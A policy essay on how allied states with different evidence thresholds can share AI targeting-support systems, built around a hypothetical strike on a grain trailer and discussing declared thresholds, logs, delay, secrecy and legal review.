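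At 14:00, A's drone films a long vehicle beside a barn. B's detector marks it as a rocket launcher, and B's analyst agrees. B and C require one reliable source before an attack. A requires two independent sources for any strike that uses its data, but nobody has told B or C. The nomination reaches C marked "confirmed", and at 14:12 C's pilot bombs the vehicle, which is actually a grain trailer.

A's ministers now learn that their drone led to a strike their own rules would have forbidden. Nobody has decided in advance who is responsible. Oktenli, who writes about autonomous systems on shared networks, names three candidates in such a case: the state whose aircraft or weapon carried out the strike, the state whose sensors and data prompted it, and the commander whose settings fixed the threshold for attacking.

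He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies share a system. The system would then apply the strictest threshold and log which one it used, and the allies would rehearse their disagreements in exercises. He designed the proposal for machines that act faster than people can review. It should be easier to apply to AI decision-support systems, where a person still has to approve the strike.

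Let *n* be the number of independent sources that a state requires. The system would then require

max(*n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>, *n*<sub>C</sub>) = max(2, 1, 1) = 2.

The detector's mark comes from A's video, so the two count as one source. At 14:03 the software holds the nomination and records that A's rule requires two sources but only one is available. At 14:20 one of B's patrols reports a grain trailer, and the aircraft goes elsewhere.

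This works only if the allies agree on what a source has to show. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Two sensors might agree on the vehicle's location without either showing that it is a launcher. A's declaration should therefore say that two sources must show what the object is, since a declaration that says only "2" could let the trailer pass verification as a launcher.

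**Delay.** In a hypothetical set of 100 nominations that each rest on one source, 80 are real launchers and 20 are farm vehicles. A second source would confirm 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the farm vehicles. In the last row, a third of the launchers drive away before the second source is available.

| Rule | Launchers hit | Farm vehicles hit | Launchers that escape |
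|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Two sources, no waiting | 72 | 2 | 8 |
| Two sources, with waiting | 48 | 2 | 32 |

With waiting, A's rule saves 18 farm vehicles and anyone in them, but lets 32 launchers escape. Those launchers may kill soldiers or civilians on the near bank, so the strictest rule is not necessarily the most humane. A could soften the rule with an exception, for instance that one source is enough when a launcher is already firing, but it would have to define "already firing" just as carefully.

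Delay also gives the other allies a reason to avoid using A's data. If B has a satellite image of the same vehicle, staff can start again without A's video, and the requirement falls to max(1, 1) = 1. After a few weeks, the strict ally's drones might be getting little use, and its government might loosen its rule to regain influence. Someone could detect this pattern by searching the log for nominations that staff had cancelled and re-entered without A's data. The rule also can't be applied to systems outside the network. Tollast and colleagues warn that an unconnected allied system may wrongly treat a site as legitimate when another force has recognised it as a risk to civilians.

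**Secrecy.** An enemy who knows that the allies need two sources can jam the drones, leave the satellites alone and move freely. In another article, Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli argues that allies should publish national authority profiles setting out when their systems may engage and when they must ask a human. But he warns that adversaries can test different allies and learn their rules from the responses. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, gives a similar reason in London Loves Business' *NATO chief refuses to reveal what would trigger Article 5* for never saying exactly what would trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause.

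The comparison is limited because governments can leave the mutual defence clause vague and decide later what it requires, whereas a targeting officer has to know the threshold in advance. The declarations can be machine-readable and still secret. The screen could show only "two sources required", without naming the ally behind the rule. Staff would soon work out which ally it was, though, if the requirement dropped to one whenever they removed A's video. The allies would have to share the secret thresholds with several hundred people, and they should plan for the enemy learning them eventually.

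**Refusal.** A state may decline to declare a threshold because it wants to stay flexible or because it doesn't have one. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a partner's AI recommendation, of which the legal adviser gets 30. The commander asks whether to apply the partner's standard or Australia's and finds no answer in published Australian doctrine, so Australia has no written rule to declare.

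A system that treats an ally's silence as consent may break that ally's rules. Treating silence as the strictest possible rule would let the ally stop every strike by doing nothing. The coalition might accept leaving out a small contributor's sensors and aircraft, but few coalitions could do without those of the United States. It would probably be better to have an officer from the silent ally approve each nomination that uses its data or aircraft, though this is slow, and on a busy night the officer may hold up nominations or start approving everything.

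The Cove's suggestions would help that officer, including a second person to approve partners' recommendations above a set level of risk and a short script for the legal adviser. One question in the script is whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the partner's standard. A 90-second window leaves time for only a few such questions.

Oktenli's proposal is untested, and its most useful part may be the log. Even if the allies never agree on thresholds, a log of which rule the system applied would let A find out what its drone had led to. All three allies need to be able to read the log, so they should settle its classification before the operation, along with the thresholds.

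### Managing differences or removing them

Some of these differences are legitimate, because Australian and German officers, for example, answer to different laws and publics. Allies have long managed such disagreements by recording them. In NATO's joint targeting doctrine, the United States notes that it defines a "target" more narrowly than the alliance does, and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. The NATO doctrine still serves its purpose, partly because the other allies know about the exception.

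Differences between allies' rules can also catch mistakes. A's stricter rule saved the people near the grain trailer. A common rule might have been looser, because thirty-two governments that have to agree on one standard will tend to choose wording they can all accept. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of judgment" would not have stopped the aircraft.

Opponents of this view can point out that the farmer's safety then depends on whose drone is overhead. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, wants additional rules for all states that would prevent AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and would require traceability and openness about any harm. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warned that if some countries set stricter thresholds for what they contribute, their partners may feel that the risks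 are not shared equally, as the crews who face the 32 escaped launchers probably would.

Tollast and colleagues want allies to align their targeting policies and procedures now, before the new systems are in place. Definitions and records are easier to align than rules about risk. Allies have no good reason to keep different meanings of "confirmed" or "independent source", or to store records that their partners cannot read after a joint strike. Agreeing on these would leave each government free to make its own decisions. How many sources to require and who may approve a strike near civilians are political choices about risk, and governments will keep making them differently. They can manage those differences if each ally knows the others' rules before the aircraft takes off.
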